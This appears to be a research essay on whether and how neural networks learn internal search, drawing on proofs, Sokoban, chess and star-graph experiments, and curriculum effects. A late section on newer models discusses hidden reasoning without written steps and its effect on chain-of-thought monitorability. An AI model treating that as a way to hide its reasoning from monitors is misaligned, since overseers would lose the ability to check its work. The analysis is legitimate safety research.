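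A language model together with its written reasoning fits the definition of retargetable search for a broad class of problems, although it is less reliable on problems that look unfamiliar. There is much less evidence for retargetable search within a single forward pass. Researchers have found lookahead there, but only for particular tasks, such as choosing a chess move or a rhyme, and they have not shown that the same mechanism can work toward a new kind of goal.

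## Which forms lower training loss on their own

A network could benefit from retargetable search and still never develop it, because gradient descent keeps only changes that lower the loss now. The relevant test for each form is whether adding a partial version of it to a network that has only the previous form lowers the loss, with the network's size and number of serial steps held fixed. Size is held fixed because a larger network would usually do better anyway. At a fixed size, a new mechanism takes up weights and layers that the old one could have used.

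The partial version doesn't have to take over the decision. It can begin as a small correction to a habit. Suppose that in the two-door maze the reward at exit D is missing on one run in ten, which makes door B the right choice, and a network learns to predict the right door. A habit that can't detect the missing reward does best by giving door A a probability of 0.9. Now let the network add λ × d to its preference for door A (measured in log-odds), where d is the lookahead score for door A minus the score for door B. As λ rises from zero, the loss at first falls at the rate

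average of (y − 0.9) × d

where y is 1 on runs when door A is right and 0 on the others. An accurate two-step lookahead gives d = 3 on ordinary runs and d = −7 when the reward is missing, so the rate is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 7 = 0.9, and λ grows. The rough evaluator gives d = −2 on every run, and the rate is exactly zero.

Lookahead can therefore be useful before it outperforms the habit, as long as it responds to something the habit misses. If the reward at D never changed, the habit would become nearly certain of door A, and even perfect lookahead would have almost nothing to correct. But a better habit could learn to respond to the missing reward directly, and in such a small maze this would take less computation than lookahead.

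### Short programs and fixed budgets

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour search when a good policy is complicated. Like johnswentworth, they think training tends to favour simple solutions, and they argue that a search procedure is a compressed version of the policy it produces, because the weights only have to encode how to find good actions. A list of every turn in one huge maze can be longer than a program that solves any maze, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions might produce the general program even if training used only one maze.

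Their second argument concerns variety. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, and there are N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits of its own in every situation uses up f(x) of the total. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. As an illustration, let P be 1,000 and let a search that contributes 20 bits cost 600 to build. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without the search and 60 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 without and 24 with, and the two options are equal at 30. The assumption that situations have nothing in common favours search, since most useful heuristics work in many situations. The model also compares finished systems, so it doesn't establish that half of a search would be worth building.

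Hubinger and colleagues thought that a penalty on computing time would have the opposite effect from a penalty on length, favouring heuristics worked out during training. Ivan Vendrov's reply, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), argues that computation is the limit that matters in practice. The shortest program for a task can be extremely slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. Programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's.

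Deep learning instead fixes the amount of computation and adjusts the weights to make the best use of it. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Every candidate that a search evaluates takes up some of these resources, which the network could have used for better heuristics. Search makes for a shorter program, but Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions strongly, if at all.

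Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Heuristics achieve little there, so little is lost by spending the computation on search instead, and a mild preference for simplicity could be enough to favor search. Evolution may be another exception, because a genome is small compared with the brain it specifies. The argument also doesn't rule out controllers, which can pursue a goal without comparing plans.

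One commenter on the post expected networks to learn many heuristics that guide an efficient search, and Vendrov agreed that this might already be happening. The later evidence of lookahead in Leela's policy network fits that view better than heuristics alone or search alone. But neither the compression argument nor the reply to it includes a measurement of how strongly training favours short programs, so they identify the relevant pressures but don't show which is stronger.

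### When the rules are simpler than the policy

The compression argument is strongest where an environment has simple rules but requires complicated behaviour. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed such an environment in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which is easiest to follow in binary. Action 0 removes the first digit after the point and shifts the others left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. The agent earns about one point whenever the first digit is 1.

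With H = 4, an agent at 0.10110 can move to 0.0110 or, by adding 0.0001, to 0.0111. The second move is better because the extra 1 will reach the front three moves later and earn a point. In general, the best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

The rule for either action can be graphed with at most three straight lines. But the best policy divides the range from 0 to 1 into 2^(H+1) pieces that alternate between the two actions, or 32 pieces for H = 4 and 2,048 for H = 10. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy earning at least 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers would therefore need exponentially many neurons.

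This can also happen in randomly generated environments. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 with similarly simple rules and a horizon of ten steps, and in 8.6% of them the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they used a second method that made the rules fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of environments.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves a related result for logic circuits. In its simplest example, the state is a row of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all the bits are 0. A small, shallow circuit can compute these rules. The value of a state depends on whether it has an even number of 1s, because flipping two bits never changes that. No circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size built only from AND, OR and NOT gates can compute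 whether the number of 1s is even. But an agent can act perfectly without knowing the value, by flipping any two 1s until fewer than two are left.

Neural networks are more powerful than these circuits. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a network of fixed depth can represent the best values in the broader family of environments that Zhu and colleagues studied. They therefore constructed two harder examples:

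- The state contains a logic puzzle like those in Jonsson and colleagues' proof about reactive plans. The agent can give up at once for 0.5 points or set the variables one at a time and earn 1 point for a solution. The rules are simple, but the best first action depends on whether the puzzle has a solution, which is hard to determine.
- The state contains a logic circuit, and each action computes the output of one gate. The agent earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1. A simple policy is to compute any gate whose inputs are already known, but knowing the value at the start requires knowing the final output in advance.

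Under standard conjectures, no transformer with fixed depth and polynomial size can represent the best policy in the first example or the best values in either example. Feng and Zhong infer that the rules of an environment are often the easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the values. When there are few actions, the policy is quite generally easier to represent than the values, because choosing the action with the highest value gives the best policy. But the rules can be harder to represent than the policy, as in an environment with complicated rules and no rewards.

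Feng and Zhong found the same ordering when they trained networks of several sizes to predict each quantity in four simulated robot environments. Errors were always largest for values, smaller for policies and smallest for the rules and rewards. This is a disadvantage for one-step lookahead, because its evaluator may be harder to learn than the policy it replaces.

The theorems describe worst cases, and realistic tasks may be much easier. Dong and colleagues found no realistic environment whose optimal action values a sufficiently large network could not approximate. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) constructs networks that approximate action values in some environments and whose size does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

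The theorems also apply to every computation a network can perform, including search. If no network of a given size and depth can represent the best policy, no such network can implement it by searching. Simple rules therefore favor search mainly when it can use more serial steps than a lookup policy, as in a recurrent network, in written reasoning or in a program that calls the network repeatedly.

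### What each step of lookahead saves

In the binary-digit environment, Dong and colleagues could calculate the benefit of each simulated step exactly. An agent that simulates k steps can act perfectly with an evaluator of 2^(H−k+1) pieces. Each extra step halves the number of pieces but doubles the number of sequences to score. The table uses H = 10.

| Steps of lookahead | Pieces in the evaluator | Sequences to score |
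|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to 2,048, the number of pieces in the best policy. A shallow network that needed a separate copy of the evaluator for every sequence would save nothing overall. Lookahead would help if the network could reuse one evaluator or skip most of the sequences.

Dong and colleagues also tested lookahead in a random environment whose best policy has 765 pieces. A standard method for learning action values did not reach near-optimal rewards, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million runs. Adding three steps of lookahead with a learned environment model brought the agent close to the best possible reward. They attribute the standard method's failure to a lack of capacity, but a network that wide can represent a policy with 765 pieces, so the difficulty probably lay partly in training.

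Another experiment supports this interpretation. A deeper network that imitates repeated one-step lookahead could, in principle, represent the complicated values, but it was hard to train even in this simple environment. On simulated robots, four steps of lookahead at test time improved a humanoid's performance considerably but made little difference in simpler tasks.

### Adding search to a trained agent

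Some researchers have added a complete search to an agent after training. These experiments favor lookahead, because the search works correctly from the start and receives additional computation, yet it often makes the agent worse.

*Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) added a tree search with exact knowledge of future states and rewards to agents that already played Atari games at a superhuman level. Scores fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was particularly severe with one-step lookahead. The original agent and its one-step version chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout and about 2% in Frostbite.

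The agents' scores were unreliable for actions that their policies rarely took, as Hamrick and colleagues suspected of MuZero. With four actions and a depth of three, 16 sequences begin with each action. If the errors in their scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the largest of the 16 errors averages about 1.8. Doubling the standard deviation raises that average to about 3.5. A rarely taken action can therefore get the highest score because its scores are noisier, even if it is a worse action.

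Hallak and colleagues estimated this unfair advantage and subtracted it from the score of every action the original policy would not have chosen. Game scores then improved with deeper search, and more than doubled in several games.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an accurate environment model doesn't guarantee that search will help either. They applied the same three-step search to TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, two agents for simulated control with similar designs and similar prediction errors. Search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all the tasks but made MR.Q consistently worse. The researchers attribute the harm to evaluators that overrate actions outside their training. Taking the lowest score from several evaluators largely corrected this, and the resulting agent outperformed leading methods, both those that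 use search and those that don't, on a set of more than 50 tasks.

Chang and colleagues also show how a partial search can fail even when the model and the evaluator are both perfect. Suppose only one of an agent's ten actions ever leads towards the reward, and any other ends its chances. Choosing the action with the highest value would work every time. If the agent instead tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions, it has a 63% chance of finding a good one. With sequences of ten actions, the chance falls to about one in ten million.

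A trained habit therefore doesn't automatically come with an evaluator that makes lookahead useful. These experiments leave open whether training could solve this problem gradually, by giving lookahead a small influence at first while improving the evaluator.

### Stepping stones in digital evolution

If search can develop only after a good model and a good evaluator exist, its development depends on whether those parts are useful earlier for something else. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues investigated a similar question with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing time. An organism could earn more computing time by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's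 computing time by 32, while performing one of the simplest functions doubled it.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn a reward only for EQU tested about 21.5 million variants on average, compared with 12.2 million for those with all nine rewards, so they did not fail for lack of attempts. No particular simpler function was essential. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

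This is strong evidence that useful intermediate stages can determine whether a complex mechanism appears, but there are several reasons to be cautious about applying it to neural networks.

- A mutation can replace, insert or delete a whole instruction, while gradient descent makes small changes to numbers.
- Evolution sometimes crossed a dip in performance. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation one step earlier that was harmful when it appeared. Gradient descent tends to move away from such changes.
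- Gradient descent has the advantage of computing a useful direction for every weight at once, while mutations are blind. A training loss also often gives credit for a partly correct answer, but EQU earned nothing unless all 32 bits were right.
- The researchers chose which functions to reward, and the simpler ones shared building blocks with EQU. Lenski and colleagues respond that this is what evolutionary theory requires. Ordinary training tasks may not reward the parts of a search in the same way.

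*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports a similar effect in neural networks. In a synthetic task where some skills depended on others, networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of data to learn one narrow skill, because the broader data acted as a curriculum. The result shows that gradient descent can also depend on learning intermediate skills first, although the skills in this task did not involve search.

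### How the forms compare

A domain-specific planner can lower training loss before it is complete. A Sokoban network that extends routes by only a few squares can solve levels with short corridors, and extending them further would lower the loss more if the training levels vary in size. But a goal input, which would let the planner accept new goals, has no effect on the loss while every training task has the same goal.

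The table gives a judgment on whether each form lowers training loss on its own under a fixed budget. Much of the experimental evidence comes from systems that ran the search outside the network, so it is weaker evidence about what would develop inside one.

| Form | What it adds | When it pays | When it does not | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup policy | a direct response to each situation | situations recur or share regularities | the right action depends on too many combinations of details | experiments for the gains, conditional proofs for the limits |
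| One-step lookahead | a comparison of immediate results | the evaluator is reliable even for actions the habit rejects | the habit is already good, or unfamiliar states get inflated scores | proof of improvement over the policy the evaluator describes; experiments with gains and losses |
| Stored prediction | distant consequences without simulation | rewards come late, or change while the layout stays the same | the layout changes, or the values are too complex to store | proofs and experiments |
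| Fixed-depth lookahead | less reliance on the evaluator | a few more steps reveal a decisive difference, and the network can reuse its evaluator or skip most sequences | the extra sequences cost more than a better evaluator would | proof for one constructed environment, mixed experiments |
| Domain-specific planner | plans that it can revise before acting | layouts vary, mistakes are hard to undo, and the network can reuse its weights | heuristics are enough, or there are too few serial steps | experiments on Sokoban, argument for other tasks |
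| Retargetable search | plans for new goals without retraining | training includes many different goals or subproblems | one goal, or a few that specialised responses can cover | mostly argument |

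## Which transitions look discontinuous

When researchers describe a change from one form of decision procedure to another as sudden, they may mean any of three things.

- In a jump in loss, the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then falls quickly. Discontinuous transitions follow this pattern.
- In a jump in mechanism, the network replaces one internal procedure with another.
- In a jump in behaviour on new problems, the network abruptly starts or stops solving problems unlike those it trained on.

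One kind of jump can occur without the others. In the two-door maze, the rough evaluator improved smoothly until the agent switched doors, so the agent's behaviour jumped but the loss did not. A jump on one task can also disappear in the average over many tasks. A network that has to choose among five options it can't tell apart has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. If it suddenly learns to choose correctly every time, but the task accounts for only one in 10,000 of its predictions, its average loss falls by about 0.00016.

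### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, propose a measure of how much a network has to learn at once. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent that updates the weights after each example or small group of examples. In the simplest case, the network receives d inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and has to learn a function that depends on only a few of them. Two such functions are

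- a staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- a product alone: x₁x₂x₃

The network has to learn which three inputs matter. On the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, finding x₁ lowers the mean squared error from 3 to 2, adding x₁x₂ lowers it to 1, and adding x₁x₂x₃ lowers it to 0. On the product x₁x₂x₃ alone, x₁ and x₂ don't help without x₃, because the answer is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The error stays at 1 until the network combines all three.

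The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any of its products adds, when the products come in the most favourable order. If Sᵢ is the set of inputs in the i-th product, then

leap = min over orderings of [ max over i of the number of inputs in Sᵢ but not in S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁ ]

The staircase has a leap of 1 and the product alone has a leap of 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, because its last product adds four new inputs.

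For a function with leap L, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of training steps grows like d^(L−1), or like d if L is 1. Each step takes about d operations for every neuron, so the total cost is

training cost ≈ d^max(L, 2)

With 100 inputs, this comes to about 10⁴ for the staircase and 10⁶ for the product alone, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The gap widens quickly for longer products. A product of six inputs would take about 10¹⁰ training steps. Adding the product of the first three as a separate term would reduce this to about 10⁴, and a full staircase would need only about 100.

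The difference comes from the strength of the gradient at the start of training. With d inputs in total, the gradient's correlation with a product of k of them is roughly d^(−(k−1)/2). When d = 100, this is about 1 for a single input but 0.01 for a product of three. For larger products, the weights on the right inputs therefore grow very slowly at first, with almost no effect on the loss. Once they have grown, the loss falls fast. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs on a sum of four products, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The loss fell in four separate drops with long plateaus between them.

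Abbe and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks whose inputs follow a bell curve, and only for functions in which every new product makes a leap of at least 2. Their proof also requires training the two layers separately and limiting the size of the weights. They conjectured that the claim also holds for ordinary SGD and deeper networks. In earlier work, the same three researchers had proved that two-layer networks can learn a staircase in a number of steps proportional to d. For inputs of +1 and −1, they also proved that any method that learns from noisy averages over the data has a complexity of at least about d^L. SGD learns from individual examples, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to it.

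The measure applies to search only by analogy. A network that has an environment model but no evaluator may be like one that has found x₁ and x₂ but not x₃. But the theory assumes that only a few inputs matter, while a planner's output may depend on every wall of a maze. Abbe and colleagues point out that when many inputs matter, even a function with a leap of 1 can be hard to learn, because finding the relevant inputs is only part of what the network must learn.

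### Star graphs: training at a single depth

Path-finding experiments on star graphs provide more direct evidence. A star graph has a central node with several branches, each a chain of the same length. The network receives the links in random order, plus the names of the central node and a target at the end of one branch. It has to name the first node on the way to the target. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the network can't choose correctly using only the links near the centre. An efficient method is to start at the target and trace the links back to the centre.

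In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reported that transformers trained to predict the path one node at a time failed completely at this task. Once the first node is known, each later node is the next one along the chain. The networks learned this shortcut and never learned to choose the first node. But transformers trained to write the path in reverse solved the task perfectly, because each step only required following one link back towards the centre.

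Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the shortcut by asking only for the first node. They trained each network on graphs of a single depth (the number of nodes in each branch) and gave no credit for intermediate steps. A small eight-layer transformer, starting from random weights, solved graphs of depth three with two to five branches but failed at depth four, whatever the number of branches. Bachmann and Nagarajan had not tested such shallow graphs, which explains why they found no success.

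Training had two stages. The network first learned to name any neighbour of the central node, which is correct one time in k if there are k branches. With five branches of depth three, this heuristic lowers the loss from 2.77, for a random guess among all 16 nodes, to 1.61. In the second stage, accuracy on new graphs either jumped to nearly 100% or did not improve at all. When it did not improve, the network memorised its training graphs. Its training loss kept falling while its loss on new graphs rose, so a falling training loss did not show that it was learning to search.

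A partial trace doesn't reduce the loss in this task. At depth four, a network that traces back two steps from the target reaches a node in the middle of a branch. It still can't identify the correct neighbour of the centre, so its loss stays at the level of the heuristic.

Xu and colleagues tried 16 and 32 layers, more attention heads and wider layers, but every version failed at depth four. Some of the wider versions also failed on depth-three graphs that the original had solved. With ten branches, the small transformer did not get through the first stage, which suggests a separate limit on how many branches it could handle.

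Larger language models handled ten branches easily but reached only slightly greater depths than smaller ones. The table shows the greatest depth at which each model did detectably better than chance. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from other data.

| Model | Examples of the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 training graphs | 3 |
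| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 graphs for fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 graphs for fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 graphs for fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 graphs for fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 graphs for fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they turned off its hidden reasoning and gave it three solved examples before each problem. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its average score fell from 0.82 at depth five to 0.63 at depth six and to chance at depth eight. Graph size does not explain the limit, since GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of depth six (13 nodes) but solved graphs with ten branches of depth three (31 nodes).

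The fine-tuned models usually either solved a type of graph almost perfectly or did no better than chance. Near the limit of what they could solve, success did not decline steadily as branches were added. At depth five, GPT-4o succeeded with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four, while Qwen 3-32B succeeded only with four and five. This looks more like training that sometimes produces a search strategy and sometimes doesn't than a task that gets harder with each branch. If so, more data or repeated training attempts might raise the limit. Xu and colleagues accept that more data could help but doubt that it would be enough, given how abruptly the models failed.

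### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Models could carry out the strategy at greater depths than those at which they could discover it. Some models trained at depth five still beat chance at depth eight, although models trained at depths six, seven or eight never did. Their performance declined gradually with depth. In many of their errors, they chose a node on the correct branch that was not next to the centre, as if the trace had stopped too early. For Qwen 2.5-7B, these made up 95% of all errors.

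The small transformer's attention patterns also suggest that it traced backwards. When it solved a graph with three or more branches, its earlier layers attended to the target and its later layers to links closer to the centre. On the graphs it failed to solve, its attention was spread almost evenly over the branches.

Writing out the trace made the task easy. When Xu and colleagues trained language models to list the nodes from the target back to the answer, the models learned within about 20 updates. They were then nearly perfect at a depth of 20, the greatest tested. Each written node had its own correct answer, so a model got credit for every step it learned.

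The researchers also taught the small transformer to write the trace, then gradually removed the written steps from its training data. With two branches, it learned to do without the steps up to depth six, three levels deeper than with direct training. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond depth three. This curriculum can therefore teach a network a procedure it doesn't discover through direct training, but the network must still be able to fit the whole procedure into one forward pass.

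Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can find a written search by small steps. They analysed a two-layer transformer that learns depth-first search under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training examples write out the search one node at a time and treat all node names alike. The transformer learns the procedure and can apply it to graphs it has never seen. Because the training examples already contain the search, the result doesn't explain how a network could discover one from final answers alone.

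### Mixing shallow and deep problems

Including shallow problems in training can provide the partial credit that training at a single depth does not. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a mixture of depths, and according to Xu and colleagues, these networks searched almost perfectly for at least 15 steps in one forward pass. They learned to merge paths, with each layer joining the stretches that earlier layers had found, much as in the doubling construction that lets a transformer's horizon grow exponentially with its number of layers.

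Once a network can merge short paths, deeper problems mostly need another round of the same operation. Shallow problems provide a training signal for the first round, and slightly deeper ones provide it for the next. Training on a mix of depths resembles a staircase of leap 1, while training at a single depth resembles a product alone. However, Saparov's group found that networks had more difficulty learning to search larger graphs.

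*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that problems can also be too hard to be useful. The networks receive a table of the direct links in a graph and have to determine which pairs of nodes are connected, directly or through other nodes. Each attention layer in the paper's simplified transformer can multiply three copies of its existing information. If that information covers paths of up to r steps, the result covers paths of up to 3r. A network with L layers can therefore recognise connections up to 3^L steps long, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three.

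Ye and colleagues proved that this limit is exact for simplified transformers without negative weights. The two-layer networks they trained were reliable only for pairs of nodes within 9 steps of each other, and the three-layer networks only for pairs within 27 steps.

A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new graphs of the same type. But its accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. No path in these graphs was longer than nine steps, which two layers are enough to handle. Adding layers and changing other training settings did not fix the problem. The failure could therefore not be detected from the low training loss.

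Ye and colleagues traced this kind of failure to a shortcut based on counting links. In a random graph, two nodes that each have many links are probably connected, so a network can often answer correctly without following any path. The rule fails on a graph with two separate groups of ten nodes, where every node is linked to all the others in its group. All the nodes have many links, so the rule wrongly predicts connections between the groups.

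The training data determine whether the network relies on the shortcut. If all the paths in a graph are short enough for the network to follow, following them finds every connection and the shortcut only adds mistakes, so gradient descent weakens the shortcut. Gradient descent strengthens it on graphs with connections too long for the network to follow, because the shortcut often gets those right. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with these long connections from the training data, both simplified and standard transformers learned to follow paths.

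The change of mechanism can be gradual. For a while during training, a one-layer network used a mixture of path-following and link-counting. Both grew in the first phase of training. In the second phase, path-following kept growing while link-counting shrank.

Together, these experiments suggest that for a network to gradually learn to search, its training has to include problems that its current procedure nearly solves, and few that the finished network could never solve by searching. Adding harder problems can help if they extend a curriculum, but it can hurt if they are too hard for the network to ever solve.

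### Newer models

The limit of seven steps may already be out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's more recent tests. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached only about six minutes on the same measure.

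OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also helped. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and adds that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once in a forward pass. Looping would give a model more serial steps and let it reuse one search operation.

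These results make it likely that newer models would do better than GPT-5.4 on star graphs. They are weaker evidence about how models learn a search procedure during training. A model can solve many maths problems partly by recalling facts and methods, and the star graphs were designed to prevent such recall. A steady improvement across many problems could also consist of many small jumps on particular skills.

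### From a lookup policy to one-step lookahead

This transition adds a prediction of each action's outcome, connected to an evaluator and a comparison. A partial version could adjust a habit's probabilities without replacing the habit.

In the two-door maze, suppose one sign shows which room has the larger reward today and another shows whether someone has swapped the rooms. If both facts are equally likely to go either way, an agent that reads only one sign chooses the right door half the time, while an agent that combines them is always right. The task has a leap of 2 because the agent must use both signs together to do better than chance.

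Now suppose room A has the larger reward on 90% of days, and the rooms are in their usual places on 90% of days. The habit of taking door A is right on 82% of days, since it also succeeds when both facts are reversed. Using either sign alone raises this to 90%, and using both raises it to 100%, so each part now helps before the other exists. Even in the harder case, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training time grows with the same power of d for a leap of 2 as for a leap of 1. A long plateau would be more likely if a network had to develop the prediction, the evaluator and the comparison all at once.

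This transition therefore looks gradual when the network already has an evaluator that responds to something the habit misses. This is a conjecture, because the lookahead in the chess experiments came from outside the network, and the star-graph experiments don't cover this transition. Xu and colleagues left out depth two because a network can solve it without lookahead, by naming the node next to the target.

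### From one step to deeper lookahead

To look further ahead, a network has to make new predictions from the results of earlier ones and keep track of what it finds. The natural partial version of this ability is looking one extra step ahead.

Whether that step helps depends on the task. In chess, looking one move further may reveal a capture, which even a crude evaluator can score as good. In the Sokoban levels with corridors, extending a route by a few squares solves the shorter ones. On star graphs of a single depth, an extra step doesn't help until the trace reaches the centre.

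The evidence is strongest for this transition. It looks discontinuous when every problem has the same depth and only the final answer earns credit, as it did in the second stage of training. It looks much more gradual when depths are mixed, although the evidence for that comes mainly from how deep the trained networks could search and less from their loss during training. Most natural data contain a mixture of depths. A collection of chess games, for example, contains forced mates in one, two and more moves, so a network that learns from it has a curriculum without anyone designing one.

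Discontinuous transitions are also sometimes possible. Training took Xu's small transformer from a heuristic to a three-step search, but failed when the gap was four steps. Leap complexity has a similar pattern, in which each additional new input multiplies the amount of training needed by about d once the leap exceeds 2. Slightly widening a moderate gap may therefore be enough to prevent search in practice rather than just delay it.

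### From fixed to variable depth

A variable-depth procedure needs a way to continue when a problem is hard, memory for unfinished work, and a rule for when to stop. A partial version might continue for one more round on some problems without detecting very accurately which ones need it.

A recurrent network already has memory and a way to continue computing, so the Sokoban agent only has to put off its next important move. Walking in a circle of four squares loses 0.4 points and solving a level earns 10, so the delay raises the expected score if it increases the chance of success by more than about four percentage points. Even a weak tendency to delay on hard levels could lower the loss, and training could then strengthen it. The trained agent's habit of circling before pushes it can't undo is consistent with this, but the studies don't show how that habit developed during training. A gradual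 transition in recurrent networks is therefore a conjecture with some experimental support.

Within one forward pass of a standard transformer, the obstacle to general-purpose search is the fixed number of layers, not a plateau in the loss. Looping the layers could remove part of this obstacle if the number of loops can vary, and written reasoning avoids it.

The star-graph models learned written search very quickly, but their training examples included each step. A model rewarded only for final answers would first have to write some useful steps without such examples. Language models' training text contains many worked solutions, which probably makes the transition to variable depth easier for them than for a network with random weights, but the experiments with written traces don't test that.

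### From one domain to any goal

The last transition requires a representation of the goal that the planner can use, in place of a goal built into the weights. It also requires predictions and heuristics that work for more than one kind of task. A planner that accepts a few different goals has made part of this transition.

The star-graph networks already have a simple version of this. Each problem has a different target, and the same weights trace a path back from it. But the goal is always to reach a given node. Learning to do this would not require a network to handle other kinds of goals, such as avoiding a node or visiting two nodes in order.

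With a single training goal, a goal input is useless unless the planner also generates its own subgoals, so the loss provides no gradient towards using one. With two goals, distinguishing between them can reduce the loss, but a few specialised responses might be enough. One shared planner becomes more efficient than specialised responses only as the variety of goals grows.

A network's behaviour on new problems could jump while its loss barely changes. Suppose a network has separate procedures for 50 training goals and gradually replaces them with one general planner. Its performance on those 50 goals might barely change, because it already handled them well, while its performance on goals outside the training data could rise sharply. The connectivity experiments show that two procedures can perform almost equally well in training and very differently on new problems, but those experiments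 involve shortcuts and path-following, not goals.

Language models now accept a broad range of goals when they reason in writing, so some route to general-purpose search exists. Their training data describe an enormous variety of goals, which makes a gradual route more likely. That the change was gradual is still a conjecture, because testing finished models can't show how they developed. A more direct test would be to train a network on a growing set of goals, save copies at regular intervals, and measure how well each copy plans for kinds of goals left out of its training data.
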